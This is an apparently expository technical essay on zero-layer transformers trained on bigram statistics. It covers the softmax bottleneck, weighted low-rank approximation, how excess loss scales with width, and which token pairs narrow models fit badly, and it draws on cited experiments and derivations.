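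A zero-layer transformer of width d does not in general learn the truncated SVD of the log-probability table, because the SVD minimises squared error in the logits, while training minimises cross-entropy. In the four-token language, the two solutions differ only slightly. The centred table has two patterns, with singular values of 2.74 and 0.51. The first separates articles from nouns, and the second records which noun an article favours. Dropping the second leaves logits of ±0.677 after an article, which give probabilities of 0.103 for each article and 0.397 for each noun. The best width-1 model has logits of ±0.693 and probabilities of 0.1 and 0.4.

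In a large table the two can differ a great deal, because cross-entropy doesn't treat all cells alike. Let δ_ji be the error in the logit of j after i, measured from the ideal value ln p(j|i) + c_i. The model's probabilities are then proportional to p(j|i) exp(δ_ji), and the divergence for current token i is

KL = ln Σ_j p(j|i) exp(δ_ji) − Σ_j p(j|i) δ_ji

For small errors, we can replace exp(δ) with 1 + δ + δ²/2 and ln(1 + x) with x − x²/2. The first-order terms cancel, which leaves

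KL ≈ ½ Σ_j p(j|i) (δ_ji − δ̄_i)²

where δ̄_i is the average error after i, weighted by p(j|i). It drops out because softmax ignores a constant added to the whole row. Multiplying by π_i and summing over current tokens gives the excess loss. Since π_i p(j|i) is p(i, j), the frequency of the pair,

L − H ≈ ½ Σ_ij p(i, j) (δ_ji − δ̄_i)²

Narrow zero-layer models therefore approximately solve a version of the SVD's problem that weights each squared error by how often the pair occurs. For the width-1 model after "the", the approximation gives 0.0245 nats, close to the exact value of 0.0253.

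The weights make a large difference. Suppose that one logit in a row is too high by 1 and the rest are right. If the successor's true probability is 0.5, the error adds 0.12 nats to the loss each time the current token appears. If its true probability is 0.001, the error adds 0.0007 nats, about 170 times less. An SVD counts the two errors equally. It will use up its patterns on the logarithms of rare events, because the logarithms of one in ten thousand and one in a million differ by more than those of 0.5 and 0.1. *Regularized Weighted Low Rank Approximation* (2019) notes an extreme case, in which a rank-1 approximation without weights may fit one highly variable column and ignore the rest of the matrix.

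The quadratic formula is inaccurate when logit errors are large. For a successor with a true probability of 0.001, it gives a loss increase of 0.0125 nats for a logit error of 5 in either direction. The exact increase is 0.13 nats if the logit is too high and 0.004 if it is too low. Overpredicting a rare successor takes probability away from all the others, whereas underpredicting it raises the loss only when it appears. In the extreme case, pairs that never occur have zero weight in the formula, but there are so many of them that setting their logits too high can still raise the loss. An SVD can't include these pairs unless the logarithm of zero is replaced with an arbitrary value, which could fill more than half the cells in GPT-2's table.

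The problem would stay easy if each weight were the product of a number for the row and a number for the column. We could then multiply the rows and columns by the square roots of those numbers, truncate the SVD of the result, and undo the scaling. Pair frequencies have this form only when p(i, j) = p(i) p(j), which means that neighbouring tokens are independent and there is no association to learn.

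Weighted problems generally have no such shortcut. *On a Problem of Weighted Low-Rank Approximation of Matrices* (2015) develops a numerical algorithm for one version that has no general closed-form solution. *Low-Rank Matrix Approximation with Weights or Missing Data is NP-hard* (2010) shows that finding the best answer is NP-hard, so no known method is efficient in the worst case. It also notes that weighted problems can have local minima, solutions that no small change improves but that aren't the best overall, while the unweighted problem has none. Worst-case hardness means that nobody can write down the trained matrices from the table alone, but it doesn't imply that tables of ordinary text are hard or settle how well gradient descent works on them.

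The practical alternative is to minimize the cross-entropy directly. Izzo (2026), in *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, did this to find out how much the softmax bottleneck restricts larger models. He collected the next-token distributions of about 84,000 contexts and trained two free matrices of width 2,560 so that the softmax of their product matched those distributions. A zero-layer transformer does the same computation, but with current tokens in place of whole contexts.

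### How the loss falls as the width grows

Nobody knows the exact rank of the table underlying real text in advance, so Ziming Liu invented a language for *Bigram 3* (January 2026). He multiplied two random matrices, of sizes V by R and R by V, to get a logit table of rank R. He then applied softmax to each row to get the transition probabilities, and used these to calculate the long-run frequency of each token. Finally, he drew pairs of tokens from this language and trained untied embedding and unembedding matrices of various widths on them.

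With 10 tokens and a rank of 3, the models' loss reached the conditional entropy at width 3 and stayed strictly above it at smaller widths, as the exact-fit condition predicts. So training found the exact fit, at least for this very small table. With 100 tokens and a rank of 20, Liu varied the width from 1 to 20 and found that the excess loss fell roughly as 1/width. This trend describes only the models narrower than 20, because an exact fit exists at width 20 and 1/width never reaches zero. It also comes from a single choice of vocabulary size and rank.

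Liu calls the second result a generalization of an earlier one, apparently the law proposed in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025), which he co-wrote. That paper uses superposition to explain why the loss of large language models falls so regularly with size. Superposition means storing more features than there are dimensions by letting their vectors overlap.

The argument for 1/width is geometric. In d dimensions, at most d vectors can be at right angles to one another, so if a model needs many more, their dot products can't all be zero. For two random vectors of length 1, the squared dot product averages 1/d, because the squared coordinates of a unit vector add up to 1 and all directions are equally likely. At a width of 768, a typical dot product, or overlap, is about 0.036. Choosing the vectors carefully doesn't help much, since with far more vectors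 than dimensions the largest overlap is at least about 1/√d. When one feature is active, each overlapping feature appears slightly active too, and the squared error from this interference is proportional to 1/d.

Liu and colleagues tested this with an autoencoder, a small network that compresses a list of features into d numbers and then reconstructs the list as closely as it can. When all the features overlapped and their frequencies were fairly even, the loss fell roughly as 1/d. It fell faster when the frequencies were more uneven. When the network stored only the most common features, the loss depended on how much of the data the dropped features accounted for.

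The autoencoder minimizes squared error, so extending its result to language models takes another step. Suppose a model's final vector points along the unembedding of the correct token. The logits of the wrong tokens are then their overlaps with that vector, and we can expand their exponentials when the overlaps are small. Liu and colleagues argue that the first-order terms cancel or add up to a quantity independent of width, which leaves the squared overlaps and hence a loss proportional to 1/d. They fitted the losses of four model families, including GPT-2 and Pythia, and found that the part related to size fell as width to the power −0.91 ± 0.04. Yizhou Liu's *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy* (2026) later fitted a different set of models, also allowing for depth and training data, and got an exponent of −0.98 ± 0.08.

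These fits are compatible with the argument but don't establish it. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, points out that the geometry assumes feature vectors spread roughly evenly in all directions, and that measurements on the unembedding don't identify what drives the loss in the rest of the network. The argument also treats every overlap as an error, but in a zero-layer transformer, tokens with similar roles should overlap. In Ziming Liu's invented language, 100 unembeddings fit into 20 dimensions with no excess loss because their overlaps reproduce the table. Interference between tokens raises the loss only when it produces the wrong logits, so this argument doesn't explain why his excess loss falls as 1/width.

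Another model of narrow bigram tables leads to a different law. Enoch and Dohmatob (2026), in *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model*, give every token a random embedding that never changes and train only the output matrix. The model has no softmax. It predicts probabilities directly and minimizes their squared error, so its width limits the rank of the probability table. If token frequencies follow Zipf's law exactly, and there is plenty of data, the excess error for widths far below V is proportional to

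ln(V/d) / ln V

This is also the share of a text made up of tokens outside the d most common. The model does about as well as if it stored the rows of the d most common tokens perfectly and stored nothing about the others. The excess falls slowly as width grows. With V = 50,257, doubling the width from 768 to 1,536 would remove only about a sixth of it, compared with half under a 1/width law. Enoch and Dohmatob found that their theory closely matched experiments on subsets of two English datasets.

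Their law is probably too pessimistic for a zero-layer transformer. With random embeddings, "cat" and "dog" get unrelated vectors even if the same words follow them, so the model can't save width by treating them alike. Training both matrices makes this possible. For example, the width-1 model of the four-token language gave the two articles a single embedding.

The Eckart–Young theorem suggests why neither law should hold for every table. If all pairs had equal weight and the errors were small, the excess loss would be proportional to the sum of the squared singular values beyond the d-th. If the k-th squared singular value is proportional to 1/k², that sum is roughly proportional to 1/d, so doubling the width halves the excess. If the squared singular values instead fall as 1/k^1.5, the sum is roughly proportional to 1/√d, so halving the excess requires four times the width.

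## How much width does the bigram table of real text need?

The width needed depends on which standard the model has to meet. *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck via Learnable Monotonic Pointwise Non-linearities* (2019) considers three for a narrow softmax model: reproducing the table of logits, reaching a low cross-entropy, and putting the most likely token first. A model can meet one and miss another. The width-1 model of the four-token language has nearly the best possible loss but leaves "cat" and "dog" tied after "the". The width-2 circle model gets every top token right, though most of its other probabilities are wrong.

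### Matching every probability

Yang and colleagues suspect that the log-probability table of natural language has a rank far above the width of any ordinary model, perhaps as high as the vocabulary size. They say this would be hard to prove because nobody has access to the true probabilities, but they give three reasons for believing it. First, the word after "north" is likely to be "korea" or "korean" in a news article about international politics, but not in a textbook on American history, and they expect such dependence on context to produce a high rank. Second, a low rank would mean that a few hundred basic patterns, added and subtracted in different amounts, generate every next-word distribution, and they know of no set of linguistic concepts that could serve as these patterns. Third, their mixture of softmaxes, which has no rank limit, predicted text better than a plain softmax.

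The first reason doesn't apply to bigrams, because a bigram table has only one row for "north", which averages over news articles and history books. The second reason is weak, because the directions in an embedding space needn't correspond to named concepts, and any change of basis gives an equally good set of directions.

The measurements behind the third reason are less clear than they look. On Penn Treebank, with a vocabulary of 10,000 words, the log-probabilities of the plain softmax model had an estimated rank of 400, the model's width. A mixture of three softmaxes had a rank of 6,467, about sixteen times as high, but this increase alone barely improved perplexity, which was 58.6 compared with 58.8 for a plain softmax model of similar size. Fifteen softmaxes raised the rank to 9,981 and lowered perplexity to 56.0, while twenty left the rank unchanged and gave slightly worse perplexity.

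Rank is a crude measure because it counts every independent direction, however weak. Sampling noise alone can push it to the maximum, because each frequency in a counted table differs from the true probability by a small random amount, and a matrix of random errors almost always has full rank. Matching a counted table exactly would therefore take a width close to the vocabulary size, even if the underlying language had a simple structure. It is more useful to measure how the error shrinks as the rank grows.

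Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Why do small language models underperform?*, measured this for 5-grams. They built tables with one row for each sequence of four tokens, giving the observed frequencies of the fifth. The texts came from IMDb film reviews, Wikipedia and the Pile, a large mixed corpus, and the tokenizers had about 30,000 and 50,000 tokens. From the singular values, they calculated the smallest possible error of a rank-d approximation, relative to the norm of the whole table. The error fell to half at 1,000 to 2,000 dimensions and became negligible only after 10,000 to 15,000. Because this error is the square root of the fraction of the table's sum of squares that the approximation misses, an error of one half means the approximation accounts for three quarters of that sum.

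These figures don't directly give the width a zero-layer transformer needs. A bigram row is a weighted average of the 5-gram rows whose contexts end in the same token, so a bigram table can't have a higher rank than the 5-gram table from the same text. It may also be much easier to approximate. Godey and colleagues approximated probabilities, while the width of a softmax model limits the rank of its logits. Their error measure also gives every context the same weight, whether it occurs once or a million times.

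A simple case shows how misleading the last two differences can be. Most sequences of four tokens occur only once in a text of moderate size, and a row counted from a single occurrence has a 1 in one column and zeros elsewhere. If every row looked like this, the squared singular values would be the numbers of rows that have a 1 in each token's column, and the best approximation with d dimensions would keep only the d most common next tokens. If those tokens followed Zipf's law, halving the error would take about 2,000 dimensions for a vocabulary of 30,000 and 2,900 for one of 50,000. These figures are close to what Godey and colleagues measured, although the same calculation leaves an error of 25% to 33% at 15,000 dimensions, where theirs was negligible. A softmax model of width 2 could fit this table arbitrarily closely, using the circle. Much of the dimensionality they found may therefore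 reflect how many different tokens appear in the text rather than how much width a softmax model would need to predict them.

### Reaching a loss near the optimum

Nobody seems to have published a curve of loss against width for a zero-layer transformer trained on real text, so the available evidence comes from models that resemble it in some respects.

Izzo tested most directly how well a narrow softmax can compress real next-token distributions. He compared his two free matrices of width 2,560 with the Pythia models, which have between 70 million and 12 billion parameters. (The 2.8-billion-parameter model has the same width.) He measured how far each was from the counted distributions using the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. The free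 matrices came far closer to the counted distributions than even the largest trained model did. Izzo concludes that Yang and colleagues' hypothesis fails for his sample, and that the softmax bottleneck can't explain most of the gap between the trained models and their data.

Izzo cautions that the sample contains about 84,000 contexts, whereas a Pythia model makes about 300 billion predictions during training. The sampled contexts occur about 254 billion times in total in the corpus, but he leaves open whether the low-rank fit would hold for a sample with many more contexts.

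This caveat matters less for bigrams, because a bigram table for Pythia's vocabulary has only about 50,000 rows. A bigger concern is that bigram rows are usually more spread out than the rows in Izzo's sample. His median context is eight tokens long, and the median entropy of the next token is only 0.24 nats, equivalent to a choice among about 1.3 equally likely tokens. Such nearly deterministic rows look complicated in a table of probabilities but are easy for a softmax model to fit. Some of his contexts are single tokens, whose distributions are bigram rows, but he reports the fit only for all lengths together and at one width.

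An older experiment gives a whole curve for bigrams. In 1997, Saul and Pereira, in *Aggregate and mixed-order Markov models for statistical language processing*, trained compressed bigram models on 78 million words of business news, with a vocabulary of 60,000 words. In their models, each current word belongs to each of C classes with some probability, and each class has its own distribution over next words:

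q(j|i) = Σ_c p(j|c) p(c|i)

This makes the table of probabilities a product of two thin matrices with inner dimension C. Together they contain 2CV numbers, as many as the matrices of a zero-layer transformer of width C. Saul and Pereira also trained the models to maximize the likelihood of the text, which is the same as minimizing cross-entropy. The excess losses below follow from the models' perplexities.

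| Classes | Training perplexity | Excess loss (nats) | Share of the one-class excess |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 964.7 | 2.05 | 100% |
| 2 | 771.2 | 1.83 | 89% |
| 4 | 541.9 | 1.48 | 72% |
| 8 | 399.5 | 1.17 | 57% |
| 16 | 328.8 | 0.98 | 48% |
| 32 | 278.9 | 0.81 | 40% |
| Full bigram table | 123.6 | 0 | 0% |

With one class, the model ignores the current word and predicts the unigram distribution. Using 32 classes removes 60% of that model's excess loss, although 32 is less than a thousandth of the vocabulary size. Progress slows as classes are added, and each of the last two doublings of the number of classes removes only about a sixth of the remaining excess. If this rate continued, the excess would still be about 0.35 nats at 768 classes, but that is an extrapolation by a factor of 24.

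A zero-layer transformer would probably do better than the class model at the same width. The class model can only average its distributions, whereas adding logits multiplies probabilities, so one direction can rule out tokens that another favours. The remaining gap of 0.81 nats also overstates the possible improvement, because some of it is noise in the training text. The full bigram table fits that noise, and it assigns zero probability to 4.5% of the words in the test text. The 32-class model had almost the same perplexity on the test text (283.2) as on the training text.

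Enoch and Dohmatob's random-embedding model predicts the excess error at larger widths. Their logarithmic law assumes an exact Zipf's law, but they found that token frequencies fall slightly more slowly, with an exponent of 0.944, in OpenWebText, a collection of web pages with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Solving their equation with these values, and assuming plenty of data, puts the excess error at 61% of its starting value at width 768 and 53% at width 1,536. Reducing it to 10% would require a width of about 31,000. They also prove that for exponents below 1, in the limit of a very large vocabulary, the excess error stays at its starting value if the width grows more slowly than the vocabulary.

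Saul and Pereira's 32 classes removed a larger share of the excess than Enoch and Dohmatob's theory allows at width 1,536. The error measures and starting points differ, but the comparison suggests that training the embeddings greatly reduces the width needed.

Scaling experiments on bigram data also exist, but they vary the size of the whole model, so they don't separate the effect of width from that of the layers. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) trained two-layer transformers on sequences generated from the bigram table of a web corpus, using GPT-2's tokenizer. They also trained them on random walks on graphs, where the current node determines the possible next ones. One random graph had 8,192 nodes with about 13 neighbours each, all equally likely to come next. On this graph, the excess loss fell as the number of parameters to the power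 −1.03, roughly in inverse proportion. Neither the graph's node frequencies nor its transition probabilities follow a power law, so a smooth decline in loss doesn't require Zipf's law.

In full language models, the output matrix seems to stop being a serious constraint at a width of about 1,000. Godey and colleagues froze several pretrained models, replaced their output matrices with ones of limited rank, and trained these on about 150 million tokens. Perplexity got noticeably worse once the rank fell below 1,000, whatever the size of the model. For a Pythia model with a billion parameters, they also compared the loss at each rank with how well a matrix of that rank could approximate the original output matrix. The loss began to rise only when the relative error exceeded 0.6, which means discarding more than a third of the sum of the matrix's squared entries, so a poor approximation of the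 matrix can still give good predictions.

In *Lost in Backpropagation*, Godey and Artzi report similar diminishing returns in models trained from scratch. Their eight models had about two billion parameters each and the same layers, but output matrices of different ranks. After 11 billion tokens, the average score on six benchmarks was 42.0 at rank 32, 49.1 at 256, 50.4 at 1,024 and 50.8 at 4,096. Godey and Artzi attribute the differences largely to slower training and not to what the models could express. It isn't obvious how a threshold of about 1,000 would change for bigrams, which have far fewer contexts than a full model but less predictable successors.

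### Getting the likeliest tokens right

The circle construction needs only width 2, but for GPT-2's vocabulary it requires embeddings about 128 million units long, which is too long for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. Near 128 million, consecutive 32-bit floating-point numbers are 8 apart, so two logits that differ by 1 will usually round to the same value.

More width solves this problem quickly. In 768 dimensions, 50,257 random unembeddings of length 1 are nearly at right angles to one another. An embedding about 16 units long that points in the direction of one of them gives the corresponding token a probability of about 99%.

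Predicting two equally likely successors is harder than predicting one. In *Bigram 1*, Ziming Liu trained small models on walks around a circle of numbered points. The models had tied embeddings and one attention layer, which could only apply a fixed matrix to the embedding because the model saw only one token at a time. When the walk always moved one step to the right, a width of 2 gave a perfect perplexity of 1. When it moved left or right with equal probability on a circle of 10 points, the best possible perplexity was 2, but the width-2 model reached only about 3. A width of 4 reached the optimum, even with 100 or 1,000 points.

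Width 2 fails because, in a plane, two tokens can tie for the highest logit only if they are neighbours on the outer edge of the set of unembeddings. After token 1, the walk goes to 0 or 2, so these must be neighbours. So must 2 and 4, 4 and 6, 6 and 8, and 8 and 0, which makes a closed ring of the even tokens. The odd tokens need a second ring, but the ten points have only one outer edge. If the model places the tokens in numerical order instead, token 1 sits between 0 and 2 and gets a share of the probability, which would account for a perplexity of about 3. *Softmax Bottleneck Makes Language Models Unable to Represent Multi-mode Word Distributions* (Chang and McCallum) describes the same obstacle in models such as GPT-2, where a single vector can't be close to all the likely next words when other words lie between them.

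A width of 4 avoids the problem for any pair of tokens, and the argument extends to larger sets. Give each token j its own angle θ_j, and let its unembedding be

(cos θ_j, sin θ_j, cos 2θ_j, sin 2θ_j, …, cos mθ_j, sin mθ_j)

This has width 2m. The logits for a given embedding then form a wave around the circle, made up of frequencies 1 to m, and the embedding determines the wave. To favour m chosen tokens with angles a_1 to a_m, pick the embedding whose wave is

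−s (1 − cos(θ − a_1)) (1 − cos(θ − a_2)) … (1 − cos(θ − a_m))

plus a constant that softmax ignores. The product is zero at the chosen tokens and negative everywhere else. As s grows, all the other tokens lose their probability, and the chosen ones share it equally. Adding a second, fixed wave with suitable values at the m chosen angles changes these shares to any desired proportions. So if each token has at most m possible successors, a model of width 2m can match the table as closely as one likes, however large the vocabulary. For m = 1 this is the original circle, and for m = 2 it gives the width of 4 that worked in Liu's experiment. He guessed that walks with k possible neighbours might need a width of 2k, and this construction shows that 2k is enough.

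No other arrangement can do better for every set of successors. By Radon's theorem, any d + 2 points in d dimensions can be split into two groups such that a weighted average of one group equals a weighted average of the other. The same weighted averages of their logits are then equal, so neither group can have all its logits above those of the other. The smaller group has at most d/2 + 1 members. A model of width 768 can therefore have unembeddings that allow any set of 384 tokens to have the highest logits, but it can't do this for every set of 385.

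These constructions again need enormous embeddings. With 50,257 evenly spaced angles and m = 2, a token between the two chosen ones trails them by only about 6 × 10⁻¹⁷ times s.

In *The Softmax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities of the Most Likely Tokens*, Basri and Jacobs (2026) prove that even a random output matrix can give accurate probabilities to the top m tokens for fairly large m, so such delicate arrangements aren't necessary. They support this with experiments on random and trained matrices, and also derive an upper limit on how many probabilities any trained matrix can specify. They think the results cast doubt on whether the softmax bottleneck significantly limits large language models.

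*neural networks learn bloom filters*, a post on the forum LessWrong, outlines a proof of this kind. Build the embedding only from the unembeddings of the m chosen tokens, in the proportions that give each of them the same logit t, and then check that every other token has a lower logit. If the unembeddings are random, the other logits scatter around zero with a standard deviation of about t√(m/(d − m)). The largest of V such values is about √(2 ln V) standard deviations above zero, so the chosen tokens stay ahead as long as

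m < d / (1 + 2 ln V)

For GPT-2's vocabulary, this rough estimate gives about 34 successor tokens at width 768 and 113 at width 2,560. A random matrix therefore needs about 23 dimensions per successor, while the best arrangement needs 2.

Real bigram rows often have more successors than that. The perplexity of Saul and Pereira's full table corresponds to about 124 equally likely successors. With their vocabulary of 60,000 words, 124 successors would need a width of about 2,900 according to the estimate for random matrices, or 248 with the best arrangement. Both figures are for arbitrary sets of successors. In real text, many of the words that follow "the" also follow "a", and a trained model can place these words together. But common words have thousands of different successors, and those outside the top hundred or so can together hold a large share of the probability. A model that gets only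 the most likely successors right can therefore still have a high loss.

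## Which token pairs does a narrow model predict badly?

The excess loss is an average over the whole table, so it doesn't show which pairs a narrow model gets wrong. Ziming Liu's experiments on invented bigram languages left open the question of which tokens incur the largest loss. Nobody seems to have published an answer for a zero-layer transformer trained on real text. But the mathematics of the loss minimum limits which errors can remain after training, and researchers have measured similar errors in larger models.

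### Errors that training leaves in place

At a minimum of the loss, every gradient is zero. Setting the gradient for e_i to zero gives

Σ_j q(j|i) u_j = Σ_j p(j|i) u_j

When the gradient on token i's embedding is zero, the average unembedding of the tokens the model predicts after i equals the average unembedding of the tokens that really follow i. Finlayson, Hewitt and colleagues apply the same condition to large language models in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*. The condition gives d equations, and the rule that probabilities sum to 1 adds one more, but each row of predictions has V entries. In the smallest GPT-2, where d = 768 and V = 50,257, a row can therefore be wrong in 50,257 − 769 = 49,488 independent ways without producing any gradient on its embedding.

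The width-1 model of the four-token language has one such error. Its unembeddings are −1 for articles and 1 for nouns, so the average unembedding depends only on the total probability of the nouns. After "the", the model gives "cat" and "dog" 0.4 each instead of 0.5 and 0.3. The average is 0.6 either way, so no change to the embedding of "the" would lower the loss.

Setting the gradient for u_j to zero gives a second condition:

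Σ_i π_i q(j|i) e_i = Σ_i π_i p(j|i) e_i

If one coordinate equals 1 in every embedding, a fully trained model's average prediction for a token j equals j's overall frequency. A model that overpredicts j after some tokens must then underpredict it after others. The width-1 model, for example, gives "cat" a probability that is 0.1 too low after "the" and 0.1 too high after "a".

### Rare current tokens

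The frequency π_i cancels out of the first condition. If the unembeddings were fixed, a rare token's embedding would therefore fit its row as well as those unembeddings allowed, as would a common token's. Frequency matters because all the rows share the unembeddings, and common tokens influence them most. The model can still fit the row of a rare adjective well if it precedes the same nouns as common adjectives, but a rare token with unusual successors may need a direction that the unembeddings don't provide.

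Predicting a rare token's row badly has little effect on the average loss. If a token appears once in a million positions and its row has a divergence of 5 nats, which is a very bad fit, it adds only 0.000005 nats to the average. A token that fills 5% of positions adds ten times as much with a divergence of only 0.001 nats. Training also fits rare rows late, because their gradients are small.

This argument follows from the loss formula. Measurements on rare contexts are hard to interpret because a row counted from one or two occurrences is mostly chance. Izzo found that in the worst-fitted tenth of his contexts, the median context occurred twice in the training corpus, compared with 3,573 times for the whole sample. One of his examples, "there are some pretty serious challenges, like", occurs once. The largest Pythia model spread its prediction over many continuations, which put it at the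 maximum distance from the counted row, although its prediction was probably more sensible than that row. Likewise, a poor fit to a rare token's counted row in a bigram table isn't necessarily a poor prediction for new text.

### Isolated pairs and interference

A token pair is isolated if it doesn't belong to a pattern that other rows of the logit table share. "Barack" followed by "Obama" is nearly isolated, whereas "the" followed by "cat" belongs to a large pattern of articles followed by nouns. If the table consisted only of isolated pairs of equal strength, each pair would be a separate pattern in its singular value decomposition, and a rank-d approximation would keep d pairs and lose the rest. A softmax model can store more than d pairs by letting their vectors overlap, which causes interference.

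Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023), in *Birth of a Transformer*, give a formula for this kind of storage. They study small transformers with random embeddings and unembeddings that never change, and train other matrices between them. A matrix W can store associations between current tokens i and next tokens j as

W = Σ_ij α_ij u_j e_iᵀ

where α_ij is the strength of each association. They call such a matrix an associative memory. To read it, we multiply by an embedding on one side and an unembedding on the other. If all the vectors have length 1 and are nearly at right angles to one another, u_jᵀ W e_i is close to α_ij, because the other terms nearly vanish. Bietti and colleagues also show that gradient descent on the cross-entropy produces a matrix of this form, plus a remnant of its starting value.

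Suppose W stores only "Barack" followed by "Obama", with a strength of 10. Raising a logit by 10 multiplies the token's odds by about 22,000, enough to raise its probability from one in 22,000 to about one half. Every other logit after "Barack" shifts by 10 times the overlap between that token's unembedding and the unembedding of "Obama". At width 768, the typical overlap is 0.036, so the typical shift is 0.36 in either direction. Among 50,000 tokens, the largest upward shift is about 1.5, which multiplies that token's odds by 4.6. This interference is harmless here because the logit for "Obama" rises much more.

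The errors grow when W holds a pair for every token, because each stored pair adds a small error, typically 10/768 ≈ 0.013, to the logits of all the others. With random signs, about 50,000 of these errors add up to a typical total of 2.9. The largest total in a row would be about 12, which is more than the right successor's logit of 10.

A zero-layer transformer can avoid this second kind of interference. Its embeddings are trainable, so it can use the weighted sum of the successors' unembeddings as the embedding itself, e_i = Σ_j α_ij u_j. The logit of any token k is then

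u_k·e_i = α_ik (u_k·u_k) + Σ_{j≠k} α_ij (u_k·u_j)

and only the successors of i interfere with one another's storage. If each successor's strength is 10, the errors grow as the square root of the number of successors:

| Successors stored for one token | Typical shift of another logit | Largest upward shift among 50,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.36 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 4.8 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 15 |

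Interference has little effect when a token has one successor, but with 100, some unrelated tokens score higher than the real successors. These figures come from random unembeddings and a simple sum, so they overstate the problem for a trained model, which can place tokens with similar roles together and adjust the embedding to cancel some of the errors. Still, they suggest that a row with many successors is harder to store than an isolated pair.

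Isolated pairs can still fail in training. *Lost in Backpropagation* tests this with SpamLang, an invented language in which each text repeats a single randomly chosen symbol, so the bigram table consists entirely of isolated pairs. Godey and Artzi trained transformers of width 576 on it, with 106 million parameters outside the embeddings and vocabularies from 1,024 to 131,072 symbols. With 16,384 symbols, the model repeated its starting symbol correctly when generating text. With 32,768, it often lapsed into other symbols. With 131,072, it didn't train properly at any learning rate they tried, even though each symbol occurred about 300 times in the data. A width of 2 would be enough in principle to represent the pairs, so these failures reflect the difficulty of finding good matrices.

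### "Barack" and "Obama"

Elhage and colleagues report that W_U W_E often seems to help represent bigram statistics that general grammatical rules don't cover, such as "Barack" followed by "Obama". This seems to conflict with the idea that narrow models struggle with isolated pairs, but their report describes the direct path in deeper transformers. The layers in those models can predict the general patterns, which leaves more of W_U W_E for exceptions. A zero-layer transformer has to fit both into W_U W_E.

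Even so, a zero-layer transformer can probably learn this pair. Suppose that "Barack" and "Obama" each make up one in 100,000 tokens, and that "Obama" nearly always follows "Barack". A model that uses only overall token frequencies has a loss of ln 100,000 ≈ 11.5 nats each time "Obama" follows "Barack". Learning the pair removes almost all of this, which lowers the average loss by about 0.000115 nats. If the trend in Saul and Pereira's class models continued to 768 classes, one more class would lower the loss by about as much, 0.00012 nats, so by this rough estimate the pair would be worth a direction of its own.

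However, "Obama" can share its direction with other tokens. Suppose this makes its logit wrong by 1 after every token except "Barack". Because "Obama" is rare, the errors would raise the loss by less than 0.00001 nats in total, under a tenth of the amount by which predicting the pair lowers it.

The pair is also easy to fit because it is nearly deterministic. Once the logit for "Obama" is far above every other token's, its exact value hardly matters. Likewise, the contexts that Izzo's trained models matched almost perfectly included fragments of templates and code with one likely continuation, such as a piece of markup that occurs 6.4 million times.

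Learning a pair that is equally predictable but a hundred times rarer would lower the average loss by only 0.0000016 nats, about 1.4% as much. The isolated pairs that a narrow model is most likely to predict badly are therefore rare ones and those in which the first token only moderately raises the probability of the second.

### A separate matrix for exceptions

One solution is to store exceptions outside the low-rank product. Hutchinson, Ostendorf and Fazel (2012), in *A sparse plus low rank maximum entropy language model*, add two matrices to get the logits:

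logits = L + S

L has low rank, like W_U W_E, and captures the regularities in the text. S is sparse (most of its entries are zero) and captures the exceptions. Each entry of S can change the logit for one token pair without changing the logits for other pairs.

Two penalties during training determine whether each pattern is stored in S or L. The penalty on S is the sum of the absolute values of its entries, and the penalty on L is the sum of its singular values. A single entry of size α adds α to either sum. Raising the logits by α for every pairing of 100 current words with 100 next words adds 10,000α to the sum if the block is stored in S, but only 100α if it is stored in L. If the penalty on L has the larger weight, an isolated pair adds less to the total penalty when it is stored in S, but a large block adds less in L.

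When a bigram version with a 5,000-word vocabulary was trained on telephone conversations about the minimum wage, its matrices learned the expected kinds of pairs. The largest entries of the sparse matrix included "new york", "united states", "social security" and "grocery store". The low-rank matrix gave high scores to "you know", "I think" and "I don't", and low scores to ungrammatical pairs such as "the a" and "my that".

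Combining the sparse and low-rank matrices lowered perplexity by 2 to 5% on conversational speech. *A Sparse Plus Low-Rank Exponential Language Model for Limited Resource Scenarios* (Hutchinson, Ostendorf and Fazel) later found the combination useful for languages with little training data too. The split between the two matrices supports the distinction between shared patterns and isolated pairs, but it depends on the two penalties, so a low-rank matrix might still be able to represent a pair that ends up in the sparse matrix.

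Zhao and colleagues contrast this with their own theory, which splits the logits into two parts. The part that grows without limit has low rank, and the part that stays finite is sparse, but it holds the proportions among all observed successors, not just exceptions. This split comes from the structure of the training problem, and the model has only one product of matrices.

### Successors that can never rank first

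*Stolen Probability* (Demeter, Kimmel and Downey, 2020) proves that a token can never be the model's top prediction, whatever the embedding, if its unembedding lies inside the convex hull of the other tokens' unembeddings. The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest convex shape that contains them. In two dimensions, it is the area enclosed by a rubber band stretched around the points.

The reason is that a point inside the hull is a weighted average of other points. If u_j = Σ_k w_k u_k, with positive weights that sum to 1, then for any embedding e,

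u_j·e = Σ_k w_k (u_k·e)

The logit of j is the same weighted average of the other tokens' logits, so it can't exceed the largest of them. At least one other token is therefore always at least as probable as j, so j's probability can never exceed one half.

For instance, we could add a fifth token, "fish", to the width-2 model of the four-token language and give it the unembedding (0, 0). The other four unembeddings average to (0, 0), so the logit of "fish" is always the average of theirs. The probability of "fish" therefore can't rise above one fifth after any token, even one that "fish" always follows in the text.

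Demeter and colleagues looked for this effect in small recurrent language models trained on Wikipedia text. They used an approximate method to identify interior words, then took the 500 that reached the highest probabilities anywhere in the training text. In a standard model of width 100, the maximum probabilities of these words averaged 0.018%. A trigram model, which counts how often each word follows the previous two, averaged 15.6% for interior words. The gap was smaller in stronger models, and one with a mixture of softmaxes and a width of 200 averaged 40%, higher than the trigram model's 31%. Demeter and colleagues set their method to flag at least 1,000 words, so the number it found doesn't measure how common the problem is.

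They then mixed trigram predictions into a width-100 model, but only in contexts that had preceded an interior word during training. Perplexity on the interior words in the test text fell from 646 to 307, while perplexity on the whole text fell only from 67.4 to 67.0. So a model can predict many words very badly with little effect on its average loss.

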